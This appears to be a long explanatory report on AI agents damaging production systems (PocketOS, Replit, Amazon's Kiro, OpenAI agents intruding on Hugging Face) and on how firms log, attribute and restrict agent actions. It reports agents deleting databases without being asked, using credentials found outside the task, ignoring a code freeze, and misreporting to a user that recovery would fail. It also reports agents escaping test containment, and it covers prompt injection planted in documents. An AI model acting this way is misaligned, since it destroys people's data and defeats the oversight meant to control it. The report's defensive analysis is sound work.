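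Suppose the retailer keeps its 200,000 customer records in a cloud database, and a faulty agent starts deleting them one at a time through data calls. At 20 calls per second, deleting them all would take 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours. A support clerk would probably notice missing customers long before then, and someone could cancel the agent's token while many of the records still existed. But the agent could delete the whole database with a single control-plane call, before anyone had time to react.

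The division is imperfect because a database account with broad permissions can also empty a table with one command. But that command leaves the database and its automatic backups in place, whereas a control-plane call can delete the database and sometimes its backups too. A single control-plane call can also do harm without deleting anything, for example by opening a private database to the internet or giving an account more permissions.

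### Reversible actions and separate environments

An action is reversible if the organisation can restore the previous state at a tolerable cost, before the loss does serious harm. Whether a deletion is reversible often depends more on the system than on the command. A soft delete marks a resource as deleted but keeps the data for a set period, while a hard delete destroys the data at once.

Restoring the data doesn't undo everything that happened in the meantime. If the retailer's shop is offline for a Saturday, some of that day's customers will have bought elsewhere. If an agent exposes a private database, closing it again won't retrieve any copies that strangers have made.

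Many companies also try to protect live systems from mistakes by having developers and agents work in staging, a test version of the software where they can try changes before customers see them. Staging protects production only if nothing an agent does there can affect a live resource. This requires separate data and credentials, which a staging environment doesn't automatically have.

TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer who clearly told a coding agent to work on copies of some files and leave the originals alone. But the test copy contained 614 folders that were really links to the live files, so when the agent cleared out the copy, it followed the links and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes.

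Newer models can still confuse test and production environments. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that in July 2026 an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data.

### PocketOS: one call on a Friday afternoon

PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database. The founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, wrote about the deletion while the current data was still missing. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives the account of Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, after the recovery. Together they describe this sequence:

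1. On Friday 24 April, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment when it ran into a credential mismatch.
2. The agent tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a virtual disk that holds a service's data. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for a credential that would let it do so and found a long-lived Railway token in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
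4. It sent one request to Railway's API with the token, the command "volumeDelete" and the volume's identifier. The API accepted the token and deleted the volume immediately.
5. The volume held the production database, and its backups disappeared from PocketOS's view along with it.

Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. Neither account explains how the agent came to send the identifier of a production volume while working in staging.

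Railway's API worked as designed. Abdelwahab explains that pipelines and deployment scripts had always relied on the rule that any command with a valid token runs. A person who deleted the same volume in Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it, but the API had no such delay.

The two accounts disagree about whether Railway's tokens could be restricted. Crane writes that they could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, so every token gave full control. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including some for a single project or environment, but admits that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. PocketOS's token had account scope, the broadest kind. Both could be partly right, because the ordinary tokens Abdelwahab lists are limited in where they work, but not in which operations they allow. Only OAuth, which Railway intended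 for outside applications, offered finer permissions.

### Recovery, dates and the reported loss

On Saturday, people arrived to collect their cars and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane had restored a three-month-old backup, the newest PocketOS could access, and spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. According to the post, three months of reservations were gone. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover them.

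According to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, Railway restored the data on Sunday, within 30 minutes of its chief executive, Jake Cooper, contacting Crane. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* describes the recovery as apparently complete. Early reports of permanent loss were therefore wrong, although they matched what Crane knew at the time. PocketOS had been without its current data for about two days before the restoration.

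Some reports also differ on dates. Leib calls Sunday the day after the incident, which would put the deletion on Saturday 25 April. Crane, posting that Saturday, dated it to the previous afternoon. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, both give 24 April. Tom's Hardware dates Crane's message about the recovery to Monday 27 April, probably because of a time difference.

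It is less clear what happened to the backups. Crane quotes a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site for all its customers. Abdelwahab doesn't specify which copy Railway used to restore the data. Either way, PocketOS couldn't restore it without Railway's help.

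Railway's *Changelog #0288* announced that volume deletions through the API would now be reversible for 48 hours, as they already were in the dashboard. Railway also began delaying the deletion of a volume's backups.

### Which safeguards would have worked alone

Each safeguard below assumes that everything else about the PocketOS case stays the same.

| Safeguard | Would it have prevented the deletion? | Damage remaining |
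|---|---|---|
| Narrow token | Yes, if it allowed only domain changes or worked only in staging | None from this request |
| Environment check | Yes, if software outside the model blocked any change to production during a staging task | None from this request |
| 48-hour delay | No | An interruption until someone undid the deletion |
| Separate backup | No | An interruption, and the loss of any data newer than the backup |

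The token needed to be limited by operation, not just by environment. PocketOS probably used it to manage the domains of its live service, so a sensible administrator might have limited it to the production environment. If such a token allowed every operation there, as Crane's description implies, the agent could still have deleted the production volume. With a token that permitted only domain changes, the request would have failed in any environment. Even then, the agent might have kept searching and found another token, since it found the first one by searching files.

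Railway's API couldn't check which environment the agent was supposed to be working in. The request included a valid token and a volume identifier, but nothing to indicate that the agent was working on staging. The host software could have supplied that information, or Railway could have let customers mark a volume as production and block ordinary tokens from deleting it. Asking the model to check would have been a weaker safeguard, since PocketOS had already given the agent written safety rules and the agent deleted the volume anyway.

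With the delay, the database would still have gone offline, but Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, so PocketOS could probably have undone the deletion that afternoon instead of waiting until Sunday. A delay works less well for data that people seldom use. If an agent deletes an archive that the finance team opens once a quarter, 48 hours may pass before anyone notices.

The value of a backup depends on its age and who can delete it. A nightly copy would have limited PocketOS's loss to less than a day of bookings, compared with three months for the copy Crane restored. It would also protect against a failed disk or a malicious employee, which a narrow agent token would not. But PocketOS's token covered the whole Railway account, so a second copy in the same account might not have been safe either. The copy should be stored where the agent can't access it with any credentials it can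 use.

### What agents write after a deletion

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. One line read "I guessed instead of verifying." Crane calls this text a confession and treats it as evidence of how the agent failed.

It is weak evidence of that. As Live Science points out, language models generate text from patterns in their training data and from the conversation so far. By the time Crane asked, the conversation presumably contained the rules, the deletion and an upset user, so an apology listing the broken rules was likely whatever had caused the deletion. PocketOS could check some of the agent's statements. It could look up whether the rules existed, and a log of tool calls would show whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation. The log could not confirm that the agent "guessed", because that is a claim about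 what happened inside the model.

An earlier deletion shows that these explanations can be wrong even about plain facts. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from Replit, a company that lets people build software by describing it. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It then told Lemkin that restoring the earlier version would not work, but he recovered the data manually.

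The deletion happened during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent changes to production but evidently did not remove the agent's ability to run the command. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent generated an explanation that mentioned panic, which is no better as evidence than the text at PocketOS. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing automatic separation of development and production databases and a planning-only mode for the agent. Separate databases would have stopped the deletion even if the agent had ignored the freeze.

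### Kiro and the "any tool" argument

In mid-December 2025, customers in part of mainland China lost access to Cost Explorer, a service for tracking what they spend on AWS, Amazon's cloud business. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, had played a central part in the interruption, but Amazon disputes that AI was to blame.

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises that report, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers let Kiro make certain changes, and the agent chose to delete the environment it was working on and build it again. The interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated Kiro as an extension of the engineer using it and gave it the same permissions. The engineer also didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS normally required.

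Amazon replied that user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", had caused the interruption, not AI, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It called the event extremely limited because it affected one service in one of 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* quotes AWS as saying that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts.

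The two versions overlap more than the argument suggests. Amazon's reply gives no duration and doesn't deny that Kiro deleted and rebuilt the environment. Both versions also include excessive permissions. They differ mainly on whether the agent's choice counts as a cause. (They also conflict over a second incident. Employees told the Financial Times that another Amazon agent had caused one, while Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS entirely false.)

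Amazon is right that permissions determine who or what can delete the environment. An engineer, an ordinary script and an agent with the same permissions could all delete it, and properly restricting those permissions would stop all three.

Engineers also make destructive mistakes. In 2017, a typing error at AWS disrupted many companies' services (King, 2017, *Here's Why Amazon's Cloud Suffered a Meltdown This Week*). Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, describes what Kiro did as a teardown and replacement through CloudFormation, an AWS service that builds resources from a written template. Deleting and recreating an environment is a quick way to repair a test system that nobody else is using, and a tired engineer could have done it to a live system by working in the wrong window. But an engineer who knew that customers were using the system would have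 had an obvious reason to look for another repair.

An ordinary script would have deleted the environment only if someone had written a deletion into it or given it the wrong target. The software company Atlassian had such an accident in April 2022, when a script deleted 883 customer sites in 23 minutes. Colleagues had checked which API function the script called and how, but not the list of identifiers it would use. The list contained the IDs of the sites themselves instead of the IDs of one old application on each site. Atlassian's API accepted both kinds without a warning. According to TechRadar, the script also ran in its "permanently delete" mode instead of the recoverable one.

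Atlassian's accident supports Amazon's view that software can destroy live systems without AI. But Atlassian's deletion was written into a script, and a more careful reviewer could have found the wrong identifiers before it ran. Nobody can review an agent's deletion until the agent proposes it. Requiring a second person's approval at that point serves the same purpose as code review for a script, and in the Financial Times account there was no such approval.

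An agent with the same permissions as an engineer can also pose a different risk, because it may have a different error rate and handle more tasks. Suppose an engineer wrongly deletes a live environment in one of every 10,000 tasks, while an agent does so in one of every 2,000 and handles five times as many tasks. The agent would cause 25 times as many deletions. These numbers are invented, and the agent's error rate could just as well be lower than the engineer's. But even at the same rate, the agent would cause five times as many deletions. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but its reply included no figures for comparison.

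The misconfigured permissions therefore made the interruption possible, and Kiro's choice caused it, if the Financial Times account is accurate. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* likewise points out that no person made this error, although one could have. Amazon's remedies included mandatory peer review for production access, but The Stack notes that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent.

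### Pipelines as an indirect route

An agent with no production credentials can still change production through a development pipeline, which uses its own credentials to release any code that passes its tests.

On Railway, for example, a customer can connect a service to GitHub so that each push of new code to a chosen branch of the code can start a release automatically. Administrators can also restrict an environment, which prevents other staff from viewing its logs, configuration and variables. Abdelwahab explains that those staff can still trigger a release by pushing code. If production is restricted, an agent using such an employee's account can't read the production database's password, but the code it pushes will run in production and can use that password.

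An agent can also cause live resources to be deleted by editing deployment settings, even if it has no permission to delete them itself. Many companies describe their cloud resources in a text file, and the pipeline creates or deletes resources until the running system matches it. Suppose the retailer asks an agent to remove unused entries from this file. The agent removes six lines that define a database used only for the year-end accounts. Every test passes because no test involves the accounts. A busy reviewer sees six deleted lines and approves the change, and the pipeline then makes the control-plane call that deletes the database.

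Damage done through a pipeline can also be harder to undo than it looks. If a release contains a faulty program, engineers can usually restore the old version within minutes. But if the release also deleted a column of customer addresses, restoring the program won't recover them, and the retailer will need a backup.

A second dispute at Amazon concerns this route. Four serious incidents hit its retail website in one week in March 2026, including one that blocked checkout for six hours. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that an internal document prepared for a meeting listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a longer series of incidents, but someone removed the phrase before the meeting. A senior executive also wrote about adding "controlled friction" to releases for the most important parts of the site.

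Amazon replied that none of the incidents involved AI-written code. It said that in one of them, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. If so, that incident resembles the one at Meta, where the agent influenced a person but changed nothing itself. The removed phrase suggests that AI-assisted changes may have contributed to earlier incidents, but it doesn't show which ones or how.

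Amazon acknowledged that its systems had let the engineer's error spread further than it should have. A release process with that weakness could spread an agent's faulty change just as widely.

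## What organisations can and cannot track

Better records might settle whether AI-assisted changes contributed to Amazon's earlier incidents. A company that wants such records for its agents has three questions to answer:

- **Inventory**: which agents exist?
- **Attribution**: which agent performed an action, and on whose authority?
- **Reconstruction**: what sequence of events led to the action?

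An organisation can know which agents it runs and still be unable to tell which one took a particular action. Suppose a retailer has a complete list of its 12 agents and finds that a customer's record is missing. The database log shows that the account "support-automation" deleted it. Four of the 12 agents share that account, so the retailer can narrow the search to those four but can't tell from the list and the log which one deleted the record.

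If each agent has its own account, and the log shows that the support agent made the deletion while acting for Dana, the retailer still doesn't know why it happened. Dana may have asked for it, the agent may have misread a ticket, or a ticket may have contained a planted instruction. To find out, the retailer needs to know what the agent read and did beforehand. Conversely, in July 2026, the AI company Hugging Face could list thousands of steps that a group of agents had taken in its systems, but didn't know whose agents they were.

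### Agents missing from the list

In January 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online, separately from the 228 whose answers Baron reports. Token Security, which sells software for finding and controlling agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. In the past year, 82% of respondents had discovered agents they hadn't known about, and 41% had done so more than once. Yet 68% were highly confident in their visibility into agents. If both questions went to everyone, at least half of respondents had discovered unknown agents and were also highly confident in their visibility (82 + 68 − 100 = 50).

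This is only partly the contradiction that the Cloud Security Alliance describes. A company that searches its systems, finds forgotten agents and adds them to its list has good reason to be more confident afterwards. The other 18% may include companies that found no unknown agents because they never searched. The announcement's headline also states that 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents, but the respondents were describing agents they had since found. The survey is good evidence that many lists were incomplete, but it doesn't show how many agents are still missing from them.

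Respondents most often found unknown agents in these places:

- Internal automation or scripting environments: 51%
- Language-model platforms, including custom assistants and plugins: 47%
- SaaS tools with built-in automation: 40%
- Workflows that developers had created: 40%

In all four, an employee can often set up an agent without buying anything new, so the purchasing department never sees a request. The people who keep the list of agents don't know about it, and the employee's own knowledge of it may be lost when they change jobs.

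An agent can also keep its access after it is no longer needed. Only 21% of respondents had a formal process for retiring agents. Suppose the retailer builds an agent in November to handle Christmas returns. By March nobody uses it, but its token can still open customer records. If the retailer's list covers only agents in active use, it will omit this agent and its token.

An earlier Cloud Security Alliance (2026) survey, which the identity software company Strata Identity paid for, drew 285 responses in September and October 2025. Only 21% of the respondents' organisations kept a real-time registry of their agents. Most could see some of their agents some of the time, but rarely all of them in one place.

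Part of the difficulty is organisational. In Baron's survey, 28% of respondents named security as the main owner of agents' identity and access, 21% development or engineering, and 19% IT, while 9% reported no clear owner. In addition, 63% agreed that different teams describe agents inconsistently. If the retailer's developers call a ticket-labelling program an agent and its security team calls it a script, their lists of agents will differ even if neither team has overlooked anything.

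### How many companies can trace an action

According to Baron's summary, 68% of organisations cannot clearly distinguish agents' activity from people's. But in the detailed results, that figure covers everyone except the 32% who can distinguish the two "very clearly", so it includes anyone who can do it fairly well. In the same sample, 69% agreed that they can trace an agent's action back to its context or initiator. So at least 37% must have reported that they can trace agents' actions but can't very clearly tell them from people's.

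Those two answers are compatible, because an organisation that cannot tell from a log entry whether a person or an agent made it may still be able to trace an action it already knows was an agent's. The retailer might do this by opening the support agent's own history, even if the order database records agents and clerks under the same names.

The Cloud Security Alliance survey for Strata produced a much lower tracing figure, 28%. The wording probably accounts for much of the gap:

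| Survey | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Baron | Agree that they can trace an agent's action to its context or initiator | 69% |
| Baron | Strongly agree with the same statement | 25% |
| Baron | Can very clearly distinguish agents' actions from people's | 32% |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Can reliably trace agents' actions to a human or system across all environments | 28% |

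A company that can trace actions in its ticketing platform but not in its cloud account could reasonably agree with the first statement and not be among the 28%. The share who strongly agree, 25%, is close to 28%, so the surveys conflict less than they appear to from the headline figures.

Even the 28% may overstate traceability, because it counts actions traced to "a human or system". Tracing a deletion to a shared service account would seem to qualify, although it doesn't show who was responsible. In the same survey, 84% doubted they could pass a compliance audit focused on agents' behaviour or access.

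These answers are all opinions, because participants did not have to trace any agent actions. A company could test its own answer by picking 20 agent actions from last month's logs and timing how long its staff take to name the agent and the person behind each one.

### One action, two log entries

How much an investigator can establish depends on what the system recorded at the time. Suppose the support agent reads customer 1190's record while working for Dana. If the agent uses Dana's identity, the log entry might be:

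```
time:        2026-11-12T10:02:03Z
user:        dana@retailer.example
action:      read
resource:    customer/1190
outcome:     success
```

If the system records delegation, the entry for the same read might be:

```
time:        2026-11-12T10:02:03Z
user:        dana@retailer.example
agent:       support-agent
instance:    a9
delegation:  d-501
action:      read
resource:    customer/1190
outcome:     success
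```

The extra fields follow a format that Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, propose. "Instance" identifies one running copy of the agent, and "delegation" identifies one grant of authority from Dana, in this case for a single task. An investigator could conclude the following from each entry:

| Question | User's identity only | Delegation recorded |
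|---|---|---|
| Whose authority permitted the read? | Dana's | Dana's |
| Did Dana or an agent make the request? | Unknown | The support agent, if the field is trustworthy |
| What else happened during the same task? | Unknown | Every other entry marked d-501 |
| Did Dana want this record opened? | Unknown | Unknown |
| Did planted text cause the read? | Unknown | Unknown |

The first entry is also unfair to Dana. If the agent opens 3,000 customer records overnight, the log shows 3,000 reads by Dana. Her manager might guess from the speed that software was involved, but wouldn't have that clue if there were only one suspicious read.

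The second entry is useful only if the retailer can trust the source of the extra fields. If the agent reports its own delegation number, a faulty or compromised agent could report the number of someone else's task. Mishra and Sharad therefore have separate software assign the number and tie it to a user whose identity the software has checked. They treat anything the agent adds as an unverified hint.

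A thief with a copy of the support agent's token could still create an entry in the order database under the agent's name. But if all the agent's real calls pass through separate software that keeps its own log, the thief's call will be missing from that log, and comparing the log with the database would reveal it.

### Which actions belong to the same task

A token with an "act" claim names the agent as well as the user, but it doesn't by itself separate two tasks that the same agent is doing for the same user. Suppose customer 1190 has written two tickets, one about a duplicate order and one about a lost parcel. Dana asks the agent to answer the first and to email the courier about the second, and the agent works on both at once. The logs show:

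| Time | System | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 10:01 | Ticketing platform | Read the ticket about the duplicate order |
| 10:02 | Customer database | Read customer 1190's record |
| 10:03 | Ticketing platform | Read the ticket about the lost parcel |
| 10:04 | Email | Send a message to the courier |

The log doesn't show whether the agent read the customer's record to answer the complaint, which would be routine, or to write the email, in which case it may have sent the customer's payment history to the courier. Four log entries can be assigned to two tasks in 2⁴ = 16 ways, and common sense rules out most of them, but not these two.

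Mishra and Sharad prove that this problem is general. Let E be the set of recorded events and D the set of delegations. The relation R ⊆ D × E pairs each event with the delegation under which it happened. Ordinary logs contain E, some attributes of each event, and sometimes links showing which call triggered which, but not R. Two versions of R can therefore fit the same logs, and no analysis of those logs alone can determine which is true.

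The remedy is to record R as events happen. A gateway, software that sits between the agents and their tools, gives each delegation an identifier and attaches it to every call. If the support agent starts a second agent, the new delegation gets its own identifier and also carries the parent delegation's, so a search for Dana's original task also finds what the second agent did. The gateway marks any call that arrives without an identifier as unknown, so that an investigator doesn't assume no agent made it.

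Mishra and Sharad simulated activity by 10,000 users and 100,000 agents to measure how badly the alternatives perform. One alternative is the trace, an identifier that programs pass along so engineers can follow a request from one system to the next. Grouping events by trace recovered a median of 6% of a delegation's events when agents called several tools in parallel, and 4% when they often retried failed steps. A typical delegation had broken into 35 unconnected pieces in the parallel case and 55 in the retry case, so any one trace covered only a small part of it.

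In a third simulation, where several agents worked together, trace grouping recovered a median of 100% of a delegation's events, but at most half for the 5% of delegations with the lowest recovery. Mishra and Sharad attribute the high median to luck, because each simulated delegation happened to produce a single connected trace.

Grouping events that happened close together did better, with a median of 100%, though it fell to 79% for the delegations it handled worst in the parallel-tool simulation. (The paper's text and its results table disagree about which of two time-based methods this was.) But the measure counts how many of the right events end up in a group and ignores any wrong ones. A method that put the whole day's activity into one group would also score 100%, yet be useless for working out what the agent sent to the courier.

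The gateway scores 100% by design because the simulation takes its correct answers from the identifiers the gateway assigns. The score also covers only calls that pass through the gateway, and each simulated call had an 80% chance of doing so. At that rate, a task with ten calls would have a complete record only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). With 95% coverage, it would have one about 60% of the time. The results show that guessing from ordinary logs can fail badly, but they don't show that a company with a gateway will have complete records.

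In a small test with real tool calls, the gateway added less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95% of them. Mishra and Sharad also count the steps an analyst needs to write typical searches, such as combining logs from different tools, and find that the number falls from between 5 and 14 to at most 3. However, the required fields include the time, user, agent, delegation, tool and type of action, while the resource is optional. A retailer that recorded only the required fields would know that the agent had read something in the customer database, but not whose record it was.

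### Measuring how far back a record goes

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures of attribution. Both use the chain of responsibility for an action, which runs from whatever carried it out back to the person who started it. Attribution completeness is the share of relevant actions for which the record contains the whole chain. Attribution chain depth is the average number of links an investigator can recover, counting back from the action until the first gap.

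Suppose Dana gives a task to the support agent, which passes part of it to a search agent, which calls an order-lookup tool. The chain has four links:

order-lookup tool ← search agent ← support agent ← Dana

If the record includes the tool, the search agent and Dana but omits the support agent, the depth is two. Dana doesn't count, because without the support agent in the record, nobody can show that the lookup began with her. A colleague's request might have led to it while Dana was using another agent.

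The two measures can give very different impressions. Suppose two systems each perform ten actions with four-link chains:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Actions with all four links recorded | 6 | 0 |
| Actions with three links recorded | 0 | 10 |
| Actions with two links recorded | 4 | 0 |
| Attribution completeness | 6 ÷ 10 = 60% | 0 ÷ 10 = 0% |
| Attribution chain depth | (6 × 4 + 4 × 2) ÷ 10 = 3.2 | (10 × 3) ÷ 10 = 3.0 |

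The depths are almost equal, but system B never identifies a person. This could easily happen at a company that gives the support agent its own identity and doesn't record who asked the agent for help. Organisations also need to compare depth with the true length of the chain, since a depth of two covers the whole chain when an action has two links.

Calculating either measure requires knowing the true chain. A company can know it in a test it set up itself, but after a real incident investigators are still trying to find it. Nian and colleagues do not report values of either measure for any system. They assess their own runtime monitoring tool and find that it records the immediate executor but only part of the chain behind it.

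One method tested for cases where the logs are gone hides a statistical pattern in the words each agent generates, so an investigator can later work out which agent wrote which part of a text. In tests with four to six agents, it correctly attributed 82% to 87% of the text's tokens (words or parts of words). With every agent identifier stripped out, it still identified the right agent 22% to 24% of the time, compared with at most about 4% for other methods. The method could help establish which agent drafted an email, but not which one deleted a database, because a deletion leaves no text to analyse.

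Reconstructing what an agent did also depends on recording the steps that failed. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, runs into a policy check, rewrites the email and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log contains only the sent email, an investigator can't tell a clean run from an attempt to get around the policy.

More log entries don't make up for a missing field. Suppose the retailer requires a supervisor's approval for every refund, but its log has no field for approvals. Even with 10,000 refunds on record, nobody could tell from the log whether any of them was approved. Nian and colleagues call such a rule undecidable from the record, which doesn't mean that the agent broke it.

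Finally, investigators need to know that nobody has altered the log. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection:

1. Anyone with access can change entries without detection.
2. The system allows new entries but no deletions or reordering.
3. Each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks the chain.
4. The system also signs entries digitally, so an outsider can check them.

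Their monitoring tool reaches the fourth level and adds a median of 8.3 milliseconds to each call, including the policy check. A model usually needs at least a second to respond, so users would hardly notice the delay. Signing a log later is much less useful because it can't rule out changes made before the signature. This matters more if the agent under investigation could write to the log.

### How OpenAI and Hugging Face matched their records

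Attribution is harder when the agent belongs to another organisation. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. For several days, neither company knew that both were investigating the same events.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, describes how the company reconstructed an attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. The company used a language model to turn the log into a timeline, which took hours instead of the usual days. It worked out which credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys. It could also tell that AI agents had carried out the attack, but it didn't know which model they ran on, and the disclosure doesn't name an operator.

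Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a technical timeline dated 27 July, later provided a more detailed record. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its account of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face recovered these actions from logs that the agents had left on a code-running service and matched them with logs from its own platform.

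OpenAI, by contrast, knew which tests it was running but not that any of them had reached Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July, based on a conference talk by OpenAI. On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI to find unexpected behaviour in one of its tests, but nothing yet connected that behaviour to Hugging Face.

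The connection came on 20 July. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on a third company's platform, and contacted Hugging Face about them. The two companies then found three matches:

- **Credentials.** Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials in response to its own intrusion.
- **A hostname.** The network name of an OpenAI server that supplied software packages had appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.
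- **An outside account.** Hugging Face had also come across the same third-party account that OpenAI's agents had used for storage.

The matches are stronger evidence together than separately. Two unrelated thieves can have copies of the same credential, so OpenAI says that match makes a shared incident possible. The hostname could have belonged to another victim whose server the attacker was misusing. But it is very unlikely that two separate intrusions would share the credentials, the server and the storage account.

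OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure. The companies established the link by comparing ordinary details that both had kept, and because OpenAI asked about the credentials. A delegation identifier would probably not have helped. Such identifiers work among systems that cooperate, but OpenAI's agents had bypassed the controls meant to contain them and could not be relied on to send Hugging Face an accurate label.

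Even the final attribution is partly unusual, because it shows whose agents they were, but nobody at OpenAI had authorised the intrusion. The agents were authorised to complete a test, and the intrusion was an unintended result of their attempts to do so.

### The cost of fuller logs

The fields that Mishra and Sharad add take up little storage. They add 247 bytes to each 341-byte event. If the retailer's agent handles 500 tickets a day with 20 calls each, that comes to about 2.5 extra megabytes a day, less than a typical phone photo.

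Logging the contents of those calls is a bigger problem. If the retailer also saves everything the agent reads and writes, after a year its log will contain the text of about 180,000 tickets, along with customers' addresses and order histories. Anyone who can search the log can read all of it, including staff without access to the customer database. The log may also contain passwords, as the coding assistant's sessions in NordLayer's case would have.

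When Hugging Face investigated the attack, its log referred to real credentials, so sending the log to an outside AI service would have exposed them. The company first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the attack commands in the log. It then used an open-weight model on its own servers, and noted afterwards that this had the advantage of keeping the credentials in-house.

Full logs can also conflict with privacy law. Nian and colleagues cite the data-minimisation principle in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which says organisations should not collect more personal data than they need. They list possible compromises, such as redaction, encryption and restricted access, but acknowledge that they haven't established which of these keep enough detail for an audit.

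One compromise is to log a fingerprint of each text instead of the text itself. If the retailer logs a fingerprint of the ticket that its agent read, it can later check whether the ticket in the ticketing platform is still the same. But if someone has edited or deleted the ticket, the retailer can't recover the original words from the fingerprint.

Mishra and Sharad leave prompts and contents out of their log entirely. The log shows which records an agent opened and where it sent something, which is often enough to work out whose data may have leaked. But it can't be used to find a planted instruction, because that would be in the omitted text.

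A record of an action also does not show why the model chose it. Mishra and Sharad give the example of an agent meant to summarise a quarter's sales. It reads the sales figures and searches the customer records, then opens a table of employees' pay and posts a detailed breakdown in a widely read Slack channel. Their log would group all four actions under one delegation, and software could flag the pay table because it is a new kind of data for that task. But the same four entries would appear if the agent had misjudged what was relevant, if the request had been badly worded, or if a document had contained an instruction to open the table.

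Asking the model afterwards why it acted doesn't settle the question, as the deletions at PocketOS and Replit showed. Reasoning the model wrote before acting is better evidence because the outcome couldn't have influenced it, but it may still leave out what drove the choice.

A company could test whether the suspicious sentence caused the agent's action by giving the same model the same inputs in an isolated copy of the system, 20 times with the sentence and 20 times without it. If the agent opened the pay table in 18 of the 20 runs with the sentence and in none without it, the sentence very probably caused the original action. The experiment requires the same version of the model and the full text of everything the agent had read, which is the most sensitive part of the log.

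## Which controls limit what an agent can do

A log records a wrong refund only after the agent has issued it, so preventing the refund requires a control that acts earlier. A company can put that control in the model's instructions, the agent's software, the agent's credential, a checkpoint between the agent and its tools, or the system that receives the request.

### Five places to put a control

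Suppose the retailer lets its support agent issue refunds of up to $100 each.

| Where the control acts | Example | What still holds if the model errs or is misled |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | "Never refund more than $100" | Nothing for certain |
| The agent's software | The host software rejects any refund call above $100 | The limit, unless the agent can change that software or get around it |
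| The credential | A token that permits refunds but no changes to customer accounts | The token can't change accounts, but the agent can refund any amount |
| A checkpoint outside the agent | A separate program compares each refund with the order | The limit and the match with the order, for every call that goes through the checkpoint |
| The receiving system | The payments service never refunds more than the customer paid | That rule, whoever sends the request |

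Instructions are still worth writing because they reduce how often the model proposes a bad call. Surapani and colleagues treat instructions and safety training as a first filter. They argue that even a failure rate of a few percent is too high for irreversible actions, since an attacker can try again.

The most common way to limit an agent is to put checks inside its own software, according to *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026). Oswal and Cadeddu object that the same team changes the agent and the check in the same release, often under the same deadline, and that one fault can disable both. They work at Aurite AI, which is building a checkpoint outside the agent, so they have an interest in the comparison.

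A thief who copies the agent's token bypasses the first two controls, and also bypasses the checkpoint unless the payments service accepts calls only from it. The token's scope and the payments service's own rules still limit what the thief can do.

Rules in the receiving system, such as Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions, cover the most callers, but that system has the least information about the task. Surapani and colleagues illustrate this with a calendar assistant. A user asks it to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a planted request to email the user's salary details to an outside address. The email service receives a valid token and an outside recipient, so it must either block all outside email or let this message through. Software close to the model can detect that the request came from an invitation, but it will miss a call that a second agent makes by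 another route. Surapani and colleagues conclude that companies need controls in several places.

### Authorisation at the moment of a tool call

Companies often set an agent's permissions when they first connect it. The WorkOS blog post *MCP* (2026) describes an agent that calls a tool for deleting a production database. The user approved a broad scope three hours earlier and the token is still valid, so the deletion goes ahead under MCP.

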